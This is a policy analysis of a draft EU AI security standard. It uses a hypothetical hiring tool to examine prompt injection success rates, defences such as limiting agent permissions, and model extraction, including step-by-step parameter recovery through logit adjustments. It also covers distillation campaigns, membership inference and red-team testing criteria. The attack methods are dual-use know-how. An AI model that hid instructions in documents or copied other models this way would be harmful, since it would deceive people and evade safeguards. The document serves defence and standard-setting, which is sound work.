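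### Falling attack rates in 2026

Developers have made their models much more resistant to prompt injection this year, but the attack success rates they publish depend heavily on what the agent does and how many attempts the attacker gets. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

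With an independent 17.8% chance of success on each attempt, attackers would have reached a 79% chance of at least one success after only eight tries. Some test scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others. An average may not show this variation, so a provider that relies on a developer's figure needs to know whether the test resembled its own product.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, did far better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic listed prompt injection as the area of agent safety that improved most. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling the model the company's "least prompt injectable model yet".

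At a success rate of 2%, the 50 applicants a year who hide instructions in their CVs would gain about one undeserved place in the ranking, instead of the 25 in the earlier illustration. But the hiring tool runs on a downloaded model that its provider has fine-tuned, so the provider cannot rely on the figures for Opus 5. Even a provider that did use Opus 5 would have to test it with CVs, because those figures come from tests with web pages and code.

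### Can anyone solve it completely?

David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He describes language models as "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

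The results for Opus 5, which came seven months later, weaken the case for pessimism about attack rates. But the model still receives instructions and data in one stream, which is the reason for that pessimism. A 2% success rate is also harder to accept for an agent that holds 10,000 job applications than for a shopping assistant, especially if the attacker can keep trying.

David C's advice supports the strict reading of Principle 3, under which a provider may sell a system only if it can prevent prompt injection or keep the consequences acceptable.

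### The five kinds of measure for a hiring agent

Suppose the provider turns the hiring tool into an agent that reads CVs, opens applicants' portfolio websites, searches earlier applications and emails invitations to interviews. The table shows how the draft's five kinds of measure could apply to this agent. Several measures come from David C and from *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

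| Kind of measure | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Delete invisible text, mark applicants' text as data and use a model that resists injection |
| Detect | Log everything the model reads and does, and investigate failed attempts to use a tool |
| Respond | Stop the agent as soon as it tries to email an address that is not in the application |
| Resolve | Remove the document, score the affected applications again and correct any invitations |
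| Control | Let the agent open only the current application, and require a recruiter to approve each invitation |

Failed injection attempts are worth investigating because attackers usually have to refine their text before it works. A CV that makes the agent request a file it is not allowed to open is a warning, even though nothing has leaked.

The survey concludes that no single control is sufficient, so a provider should combine several, but limiting what the agent can access deserves more effort than filtering out attacks. Suppose all 50 attackers a year want copies of other people's applications, and a filter stops each of them with a probability of 95%. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the agent can open all 10,000 applications, that one success could expose every applicant. Restricting the agent to the application it is processing would let attackers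 see only their own applications, even if all 50 got past the filter.

Limiting permissions works better here because it does not depend on recognising the attack. The filter has to catch every new wording, while ordinary software can refuse access to a file whatever the model outputs. David C cites a rule from a discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the hiring agent reads a CV, it should be able to do only what an applicant could.

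A drawback of the rule is that an agent with an applicant's privileges cannot invite anyone to an interview. The provider could instead have an ordinary program send a standard invitation to the address on the application form once a recruiter has approved it. The agent would then be less flexible. For example, it could not negotiate a new date by email while it had access to the applicant database. Recruiters may also approve invitations without checking them in a busy week, so the limits on access should not depend on their attention.

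Clause 10.6 should make such limits compulsory. It could require the provider to assume that anyone whose text the model reads can make the model follow any instruction, and to show that the resulting harm would still be acceptable. Removing a permission usually costs little, so a small provider could rarely claim under Principle 3 that doing so was not reasonably attainable. The clause should also name prompt injection as a threat that all five kinds of measure must address, unless it already does.

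Permissions cannot protect the ranking itself, because the tool has to read a CV to score it. The provider could make the ranking harder to manipulate by having the model fill in a fixed form, with entries such as years of experience and qualifications, and letting an ordinary program calculate the score. A hidden instruction could still make the model enter 15 years of experience instead of five, but an applicant can achieve the same by lying in the CV, and a recruiter can check the number against the employment dates. The form would miss qualities that are hard to record in fixed entries, so the provider would have to weigh that loss against the lower risk of manipulation.

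## Can the copying of models and the leaking of training data be limited?

Some attackers try to extract information from a system without changing its behaviour. prEN 18282 covers these attacks in clause 10.4, "Confidentiality attacks" (two to three pages), and clause 11.6, "Confidentiality testing" (less than a page). The subclauses of 10.4 on response, resolution and control all start on the same page, so prevention and detection take up most of the clause. This emphasis makes sense because a provider can do little about information that has already leaked.

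### Four kinds of leak

The definition in the iTeh Standards preview covers attacks that extract, infer or reconstruct sensitive information about training data, model parameters or "proprietary system behaviour". The last category includes system prompts, the standing instructions a provider gives to a language model.

| Attack | Example | First victim |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Someone sends a grey picture to a company's face recognition system and keeps every change that raises the score for "employee 17", until a likeness appears | The employee |
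| Membership inference | An employer discovers that one of its staff is in the hiring tool's training data, and so has been applying for other jobs | The member of staff |
| Model extraction | A rival submits invented CVs and trains its own model on the scores | The provider |
| Exposure of the system prompt | An applicant gets the tool to print its scoring instructions and writes a CV to match | Other applicants |

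The draft mentions membership inference without defining it. The cross-reference leads to the entry for "inference", which covers drawing conclusions from premises in general. A one-line definition like the one in arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary of the ETSI baseline, would fix this.

The draft is also unclear about the CVs that people submit while the tool is running. It calls their theft "model input theft", but its definition of a confidentiality attack does not list input data among the examples. Working Group 5 should add a note classifying model input theft as a confidentiality attack, as it did for model theft. Otherwise a provider might protect old applications better than new ones.

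### Whom do these measures protect?

Leaked training data harms the people whose data it contains, who may never have used the system, while a copied model harms its owner first. One could therefore argue that clause 10.4 should focus on training data and leave model copying to contracts and trade secret law.

But copying can also make the original system less safe. An attacker with a copy can prepare evasion attacks offline, where query limits and monitoring don't apply. For example, a vandal could use a copy of the lift's door camera model to design a printed pattern that hides people from it.

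Companies that develop the largest models give a different reason. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that copying can reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. For example, a copy may write code well but retain little of the original's safety training. This matters less for the hiring tool, whose main safeguard is the recruiter who reads the top applications. A rival that sold a copy of the tool in the EU under its own name would also be a provider, with all of a provider's duties.

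Providers should therefore decide how much effort to put into preventing copying based on how much a copy would help someone attack the system. The model's value to its owner is also a good reason to protect it, but a standard for the AI Act doesn't need to require protection for that reason.

### Recovering a layer for less than $20

A copy can match the original in two ways. It can perform about as well on some set of tasks, which researchers call accuracy, or it can give nearly the same output for every input, which they call fidelity. A rival business needs only accuracy, but someone preparing an evasion attack would prefer fidelity because they want the copy to make the same mistakes as the original.

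Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered actual parameters of commercial models through their public interfaces. The attack targets the last layer of a language model, which converts a list of internal numbers into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the list of h internal numbers, W is the last layer and z is the list of scores. A model might produce 50,000 scores from only 2,048 internal numbers, so the scores are far less independent than they look. The attacker can use this as follows:

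1. Send more than h random prompts and record the full list of scores for each.
2. Count how many of these lists are independent, meaning that no combination of the others produces them. The count stops rising at h, which reveals the width of the model.
3. Factorise the table of scores with a standard method, singular value decomposition. This gives W, except for a linear transformation that the attack cannot determine.

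The commercial interfaces returned probabilities for only the few most likely word pieces, but they let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen word pieces. By varying these adjustments, Carlini and colleagues could calculate the remaining scores. They extracted the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

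One layer is a small part of a model and not enough to run a product. Whether copying one counts as model theft under the draft is debatable, because the definition covers copying a model's parameters "or sufficient parts thereof". OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. A provider can test for this kind of leak because it has a precise cause and anyone can repeat the attack after a fix. The hiring tool is not exposed to this attack if it returns only one score per CV.

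### Copying by imitation

Most copying does not recover any parameters. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) contains much larger numbers:

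| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies, including the first four in the table, and lists Claude and versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

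Limits on queries per account would have done little against these campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 each. A daily limit of 1,000 would not have affected the average account. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, the average account sent about 670 exchanges in total. Banning accounts also had limited effect. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

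It is harder to tell how much the copiers gained. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact" and points out that training on another model's outputs sometimes makes the new model worse. But Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, though it has better data on this than anyone outside those companies. The number of exchanges is poor evidence of how good a copy is, but it shows that determined copiers can get past account limits.

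The hiring tool would be much easier to copy than Claude. It has one task and returns one number, so a few thousand invented CVs might be enough. Its provider would have far fewer suspicious queries to notice.

Some of the campaigns also exposed ordinary users' data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training, while Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through Claude. The forwarded material included names, email addresses and company data. If the hiring tool's provider used such a model through an online service, applicants' CVs could reach a company the provider had never chosen. Clause 10.4 may not cover this, because the leak comes from a supplier rather than an outside attacker. The provider would have to rely on its contract and data protection law.

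### What monitoring can achieve

A single request from someone trying to copy a model usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks for a data analysis with complete reasoning, which any customer might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are further signs. For the hiring tool, another sign would be an employer uploading hundreds of CVs for a job it has never advertised. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that every common copying method also has benign uses, so detection remains difficult.

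In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that this data was the text of Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps before an answer. This is a large improvement, but the remaining data may still be enough to make useful copies. If the same cut applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. By comparison, Moonshot's campaign in February had involved only 3.4 million. Anthropic's figures also exclude any extraction it does not recognise.

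This success would be hard to repeat with a hiring tool. Anthropic can hide Claude's reasoning and still give customers a useful answer, but a rival copying a hiring tool wants the ranking itself, which the provider has to show to every employer that uses the tool.

### What the defences cost honest users

Monitoring sometimes blocks legitimate requests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers below 0.1%, but adds that customers may have to pay for the requests that are wrongly blocked. At a rate of 0.1%, a hiring tool that handles 10,000 applications a year would wrongly block ten. The tool should pass blocked applications to a recruiter rather than discard them, because a wrongly blocked applicant could lose the chance of a job.

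Changes to an interface can also create work for other developers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains a rule that stops customers from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the model's encrypted reasoning. People trying to copy Claude use such edits to make it reveal that reasoning, but honest developers also use them, for instance to shorten a long conversation. Those developers may have to adjust their software, and in the meantime they can drop the reasoning, but this can greatly increase the amount of text they pay for.

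The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends subtly altering responses to suspected copiers to make the collected data less useful. Providers of high-risk systems should not do this. If the monitoring system wrongly suspected an honest employer, a hiring tool would give that employer a deliberately false ranking, which would harm applicants. Clause 10.4 should prohibit such secret alterations and require providers to refuse or delay suspicious requests openly.

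A gentler option is to make the outputs less detailed. A score from 0 to 100 with three decimal places can take 100,001 values, which is about 16.6 bits of information. Sorting applicants into five bands gives at most 2.3 bits, so someone copying the model would need about seven times as many queries to get the same amount of information. Recruiters could no longer rank applicants within a band, but that may matter little, since a difference of 0.01 points between two applicants probably means nothing.

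Watermarks can help to prove copying but do not prevent it. The provider could train its model to give odd scores to 20 secret CVs so strange that no real applicant would submit them. If an independent model has a one in ten chance of matching each odd score, the chance of it matching at least ten of the 20 is about 1 in 140,000. This works well against someone who takes the model file, but is less reliable against a rival that invents its own CVs and trains a model on the scores the provider's model gives them, because the rival's model may never learn the odd scores. Putting a faint pattern into every score would solve that problem but make every applicant's score slightly less accurate.

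### Can attackers tell who was in the training data?

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method of membership inference, in which the attacker trains imitation models, some with a particular record and some without it, then checks which group the real model's outputs resemble. The method works because models often respond a little differently to examples they trained on than to new ones. This signal is weak in large language models, which train on enormous datasets and process each text only a few times.

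Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in a model's training data. They applied one of the strongest known attacks to language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using imitation models that they trained on more than 20 billion word pieces. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training data, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

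This is fairly reassuring about a base model's training text, but less so about the hiring tool's own data. Fine-tuning typically uses a small dataset, often repeated several times, which should make the signal stronger.

An average can also hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 2% of past applicants with certainty, perhaps those with unusual careers, and guesses at random for the other 98%. Its AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51, which looks almost harmless. Clause 11.6 should therefore require measuring the share of training records an attack finds at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%.

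### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the trained model. During training, the developer caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training method and S any set of possible results. The method is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

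A small ε means that the result would be almost equally likely with or without the record. δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the first part of the guarantee fails. If S contains all the results for which an attacker would conclude "this person was in the data", the formula turns into a limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of the people in the data, ignoring δ. Suppose the attacker checks 1,000 people, 20 of whom were in the hiring tool's data. The best possible attack would correctly identify 0.54 of them on average and wrongly flag 9.8 others, so about 95% of the people it flagged would not have been in the data.

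With ε = 8, the limit becomes 2,981 × 1%, or 2,981%, which is useless because no rate can exceed 100%. At this false-positive rate, the formula gives no useful limit once ε passes 4.6. With ε = 8, it still limits a more cautious attacker, who accepts only one false alarm in 10,000, to a true-positive rate of about 30%. An inspector therefore learns very little from a provider that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε.

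The provider also has to define what counts as one record. Someone who applied for five jobs may have five records in the hiring tool's data. If ε is 1 for each record, it can be as high as 5 for the person, which is too high to give a useful limit at 1% false positives. The same problem affects a face recognition system that has 50 photos of each employee.

Differential privacy makes the model less accurate. The noise that hides individual people can also hide rare but real patterns, so a hiring tool might become worse at judging applicants from small groups or with uncommon qualifications. The provider would need to check for this before using a small ε, because unfair rankings could harm more people than membership inference does. Differential privacy also does not prevent a rival from copying the model, since the rival wants the model's general behaviour and not the details of any one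 record.

### Which goals a test can verify

A provider is in a good position to test for leaks of training data because it knows who is in the data. The hiring tool's provider could keep 1,000 past applicants out of the fine-tuning data, then run a membership inference attack on them and on 1,000 applicants who were included. Suppose the attack wrongly identifies ten of the excluded applicants as included and correctly identifies 100 of the included ones. The true-positive rate is then 10% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the provider had claimed an ε of 1 per person, this result would almost certainly mean it had made a mistake in the training or the calculation.

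Such a test needs a strong attack. Hayes and colleagues describe the success of weaker attacks, which avoid training imitation models, as close to arbitrary, so passing one provides very little assurance. Clause 11.6 should require imitation models where the provider can afford to train them, which is more realistic for fine-tuning than for a base model.

No test can prove that every attempt to extract the system prompt will fail, because prompt injection has no complete solution. The provider can instead write the prompt as if outsiders will read it. The prompt should contain no passwords or personal data, which an inspector can verify by reading it. If applicants could cheat by learning the scoring instructions, the provider should improve the scoring.

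| Goal | Test before sale | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot identify training records | Measures the leak for a given attack; differential privacy adds a proof if ε is small | Adds little, since an attacker may need few queries |
| Outsiders cannot reconstruct training records | Can reveal leaks but cannot rule out better attacks | May notice long series of similar queries |
| The interface does not reveal parameters | Works for known attacks | Adds little |
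| A leaked system prompt does no harm | An inspector can read the prompt | Shows whether the prompt has leaked |
| Copying the model takes many queries | The provider can make a copy and count them | Cannot measure this |
| Nobody is copying the model | Impossible | The only source of evidence, and an incomplete one |

The provider can use its own copying test to decide how many queries should trigger an alarm. For example, it might find that 5,000 invented CVs are enough to train a copy that agrees with the hiring tool on 95% of applicants. An alarm at 10,000 CVs would then come too late, and so would an alarm at 1,000 per account if a rival split the CVs evenly across six accounts. The provider would have to add up the queries from accounts that appear to belong together and investigate well before the total reached 5,000.

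## Can tests show that a system is secure enough?

A test may show that copying the hiring tool's model takes 5,000 invented CVs, but somebody still has to decide whether that makes the model secure enough. According to its scope, prEN 18282 will provide "objective criteria" for decisions of this kind. DIN's project page doesn't mention these criteria in its description of the scope. That description may be a newer version or just a summary, so the published standard might not include the criteria.

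Such criteria would naturally belong in clause 11, "Verification and testing requirements", which is about three pages long and ends with a subclause on acceptance criteria.

### When to test, and for what

Clause 11.2 covers "life cycle triggers", presumably events after which the provider has to test again. The hiring tool needs such a rule because its provider retrains it every month, and a test from January may no longer apply to the model that ranks applicants in June. Other plausible triggers are a new base model, a new permission such as access to email, and the publication of an attack that works on similar systems. Providers could easily overlook a new attack because nothing in their product has changed. The phrase "evolution of threats" appears in a heading in Annex A, but that annex is optional guidance. Clause 11.2 should list new attacks as a trigger, if it doesn't already.

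The AI Act also requires a provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43(4) of the 2024 text). For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The hiring tool's monthly retraining could therefore continue for years without a new assessment, which makes clause 11.2 more important. A reasonable rule would be to test the system against a short set of known attacks after every retraining and to run a full test once a year.

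Clause 11.3 is about types of test, and the headings after it suggest five: tests for poisoning, tests for altered inputs, tests for confidentiality attacks, "Model or algorithm exploitation testing" (11.7) and "Composite and red-team testing" (11.8).

### When does a weakness become a model flaw?

Clause 11.7 is probably the test for model flaws, since the other attacks listed in Article 15(5) have their own tests. The measures against model flaws are in clause 10.5, which is one to two pages long.

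The definition of a model flaw in the iTeh Standards preview contradicts itself. It describes a model flaw as a weakness "that is exploited" to compromise the system, but a note says that model flaws exist independently of external attacks. The hiring tool's failure to read past page three is therefore a model flaw from the start according to the note, but only once a candidate exploits it according to the main definition. A provider could use the main definition to argue that a new product has no model flaws to prevent under clause 10.5 or to find before sale under clause 11.7.

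Working Group 5 can fix this easily by reusing the words "can be exploited" from the draft's definition of an operational vulnerability.

Another note gives three origins of model flaws, which might look like this in the hiring tool:

- **Design choices:** the tool ignores everything after page three.
- **Implementation errors:** the tool counts overlapping jobs twice, so two five-year jobs held at the same time become ten years of experience.
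- **Insufficient constraints:** the model rewards certificates that have nothing to do with the job, so an applicant who lists 60 of them beats a better one.

Many flaws of this kind produce the same result every time, so they are easier to test for than attacks that succeed only sometimes. A tester can move a paragraph from page two to page four and compare the scores. One comparison may reveal the flaw, and repeating it after the repair shows whether the repair worked. The standard could forbid providers from selling a system with a known flaw of this kind that they could fix completely. For weaknesses without a complete fix, such as a language model's tendency to obey instructions in a CV, the standard would need to limit how often attacks may succeed.

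### What a red team can establish

A composite test presumably combines several attacks, which is useful because a system can pass a separate test for each attack and still fail when they are combined. For example, a CV-writing service could copy the hiring tool's model, use the copy to find the synonyms that raise a score most, and upload only the finished CV. A test of altered inputs would miss this if it limited the attacker to a few uploads, because the service tries out the synonyms on the copy.

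In a red-team test, the testers choose their own methods, so the result depends heavily on who they are. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, for example, human competitors succeeded in all of the selected scenarios, while the automated search failed in almost a third of them. A provider that had relied only on the automated search would have considered those scenarios safe.

Red-team tests are therefore difficult to reconcile with the Commission's demand for reproducible tests. Anyone can repeat a recorded attack that worked, but if two experts find nothing in five days, another pair might still find something. Clause 11.8 should treat red-team tests as a way to discover attacks and require providers to add every successful attack to the set they run after each trigger. It should not accept a red team's failure to find an attack as sufficient evidence of security.

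Two teams that work independently can also give a rough estimate of how many attacks both have missed, using a method similar to the one ecologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose the first team finds 12 working attacks and the second finds 10, with four in common. The second team found a third of the first team's attacks. If it also found a third of all the attacks that exist, there are 30 in total. The teams found 18 between them, so about 12 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy attacks first.

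### Does clause 11.9 contain any figures?

Nobody who has read clause 11.9 seems to have said publicly whether it sets minimum results, but its length is a clue. In DIN's edition, clauses 11.8 and 11.9 and the first three subclauses of clause 12 all start on page 40, so clause 11.9 can hardly be longer than a few short paragraphs. That is too short to set separate limits for each kind of attack and for products as different as a lift and a hiring tool. It might contain one general figure, but more likely it requires providers to set their own criteria and document the results.

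Criteria set by the provider could still be objective, even with different limits for different products, as long as two competent inspectors with the same file would normally reach the same decision. They might well disagree if clause 11.9 only requires results "appropriate to the risks". Specifying how to calculate the limit from the possible harm, and how to show that the system stays below it, would greatly reduce that disagreement.

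### How much the Commission and the JRC want spelled out

*Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes the Act's high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract, with technical standards meant to make them more prescriptive. Under the checklist that the European Commission will use, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably. If clause 11.9 required only "appropriate" results, it would probably fail this criterion, since "appropriate" is the Act's own word.

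The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content, so it can't add a figure itself. It has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, because that standard has a different concept of risk and a different objective.

Time may be a bigger obstacle, because if CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, criticism of clause 11.9 cannot be addressed until the second edition.

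The JRC's 2024 brief calls for providers to demonstrate that their risk measures work through tests with suitable "metrics and thresholds". For accuracy, it accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe thresholds for every high-risk system, but says they should ensure that the thresholds providers select are demonstrably appropriate and effective. This approach would also be sensible for clause 11.9.

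### The case against fixed figures

The draft leaves the choice of technique open because defences are still evolving, and this is also the main argument against fixed figures. If the standard allowed attacks using hidden instructions to succeed 5% of the time, that limit might be impossible for a small downloaded model to meet and too easy for one as resistant as Claude Opus 5. The limit would become easier to meet as models improved, but meeting it would still be enough to satisfy the standard until JTC 21 revised it.

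A system could also meet a fixed figure and still be vulnerable to attacks outside the test. The image defence with decoy labels would have passed a requirement of 50% accuracy under a fixed set of attacks, but its accuracy fell below 30% under an adapted attack.

Both objections are convincing against figures tied to a particular set of attacks, but weaker against a limit on harm. For example, a limit on how many applicants may lose an interview to someone who cheats does not need to change whenever someone publishes a new attack.

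In safety regulation, the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") combines a fixed upper limit on risk with room for judgement. A risk above the limit is normally unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the limit, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* cites research on this principle in examining how to determine whether controls are "appropriate".

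The draft can have both objective criteria and an exception for justified alternatives. Principle 3 allows alternatives to "specific techniques" but does not mention alternative results. A provider could therefore replace a filter with human review if the whole system still passed the same test. If a provider could also justify a worse result, the criteria would no longer be objective in any useful sense.

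### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester hides instructions in 300 CVs and none of them works. The attack's success rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it is even lower for higher values of p. If all 300 attempts fail, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

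This may not be good enough. If 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the test.

| Attempts in the test, none successful | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
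| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Suppose testers want to show that an attacker who makes k attempts has at most a small probability q of succeeding. As a rule of thumb, they need to make about 3k/q test attempts without a success. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts and a probability of 1%, that is 30,000 test attempts. Software can generate that many, but human testers who spent ten minutes on each would need 5,000 hours.

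The number of attempts to assume depends on the attack. An applicant who can upload only once has one chance to cheat, so a 1% success rate might be acceptable. The same rate would be far too high for an agent that can open every application.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. A tester might write 30 attacks and reword each one ten times. If all ten versions of an attack always succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1.0% to 9.5%.

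An average can also hide differences between attacks. If one of 100 types of hidden instruction always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 1%, but anyone who knows which one works succeeds every time. Providers should therefore report results for each type of attack separately.

Attackers who adapt cause the largest error in estimates of attack success. Fixed attacks on the prompt injection defence MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Running the fixed attacks 30,000 times would only have made the 2% estimate more precise.

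### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. The hiring tool's provider therefore designs the test, runs it and decides whether the result is good enough.

This makes it easy to pass by luck. Suppose the provider's criterion is no successful attacks in 300 attempts, and the true success rate is 1%. The tool fails this test 95% of the time. But if the provider runs the test ten times with new attempts and reports only the best result, the tool has a 40% chance of passing. An inspector who saw only that report would have no reason to object, because its figures would be accurate.

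Under Annex VII to the 2024 text, a notified body can ask for further evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It could therefore reject tests that use weak attacks even if clause 11.9 did not define "weak". Clear criteria would still help, because providers can generally choose their notified body, and vague criteria would give them a reason to choose a lenient one.

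A vague clause 11.9 could let providers of biometric systems avoid an outside check, because they can assess their own systems if they apply harmonised standards. A company could set itself an easy limit, meet it and then do its own assessment. The European Commission could prevent this by restricting clause 11.9 when it cites the standard, because Article 43 would then require a notified body's assessment for the restricted part.

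A restriction would not help with the hiring tool, because its provider does its own assessment whether or not a standard exists. According to the JRC brief, the separate standard on conformity assessment should set criteria for the competence of assessors, including those who assess their own company's systems. prEN 18282 can hardly do this, because the Commission's checklist rules out requirements about a company's competence. The conformity assessment standard was still unfinished in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), so a provider with eight employees has no harmonised standard that explains who is qualified to test its tool.

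### A criterion that an inspector could check

A criterion for the hiring tool could be based on the harm to applicants. Suppose 50 applicants a year hide instructions in their CVs, and at most one undeserved interview a year is acceptable on average. Then no more than 2% of these attacks may succeed. This limit applies to the whole system, including the recruiters who review the ranking, so an attack succeeds only if it leads to an interview.

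The provider could choose among several tests that are equally strict with a bad tool:

| Independent attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 5% | 47% |
| 236 | 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 313 | 2 | 5% | 79% |

The smallest test costs the least, but a good tool with a success rate of 0.5% would fail it more than half the time. A provider confident in its tool therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test. The provider must choose the test in advance, because otherwise it could stop as soon as the results looked good.

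In the language of a standard, clause 11.9 could require the following:

- Before testing, the provider shall record what counts as a successful attack, the highest acceptable success rate, and the harm to people from which it calculated that rate.
- The provider shall estimate how many attempts real attackers can make and include this number in the calculation.
- The system shall pass only if the upper limit of the success rate, at 95% confidence, is no higher than the acceptable rate.
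- The provider shall document every test run. After a failed run, it shall change the system and use new attacks before testing again.
- A system with alternative measures under Principle 3 shall pass the same test.

An inspector could check most of this from the technical documentation and repeat a sample of the attacks. The provider could still choose a convenient limit, such as ten undeserved interviews a year instead of one. The standard should therefore set upper limits for broad categories of harm, which the provider could lower but not raise.

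For the most serious harms, the criterion should be that no wrong output from the AI system can cause an injury by itself, rather than that attacks rarely succeed. This is also more practical to test. If a lift door relies on a camera, the manufacturer can check that a wrong output from the camera cannot cause an injury by putting a test dummy between the doors. To show that fewer than one attack in a million makes the door close on a passenger, the manufacturer would need about three million attempts without a success.

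The choice of attacks remains the hardest part to standardise. Under Article 15(2) of the Act, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and Nolte and colleagues wrote their legal analysis partly to inform this work. Experts could keep the attacks current by updating a benchmark every few months, but prEN 18282 has no normative references, so it could not make an outside benchmark binding. Working Group 5 could instead require providers to include the strongest relevant attacks published up to three months before the test. Inspectors and providers would sometimes disagree about which attacks were strongest, but they could settle many of these disputes by running the competing attacks on the system.
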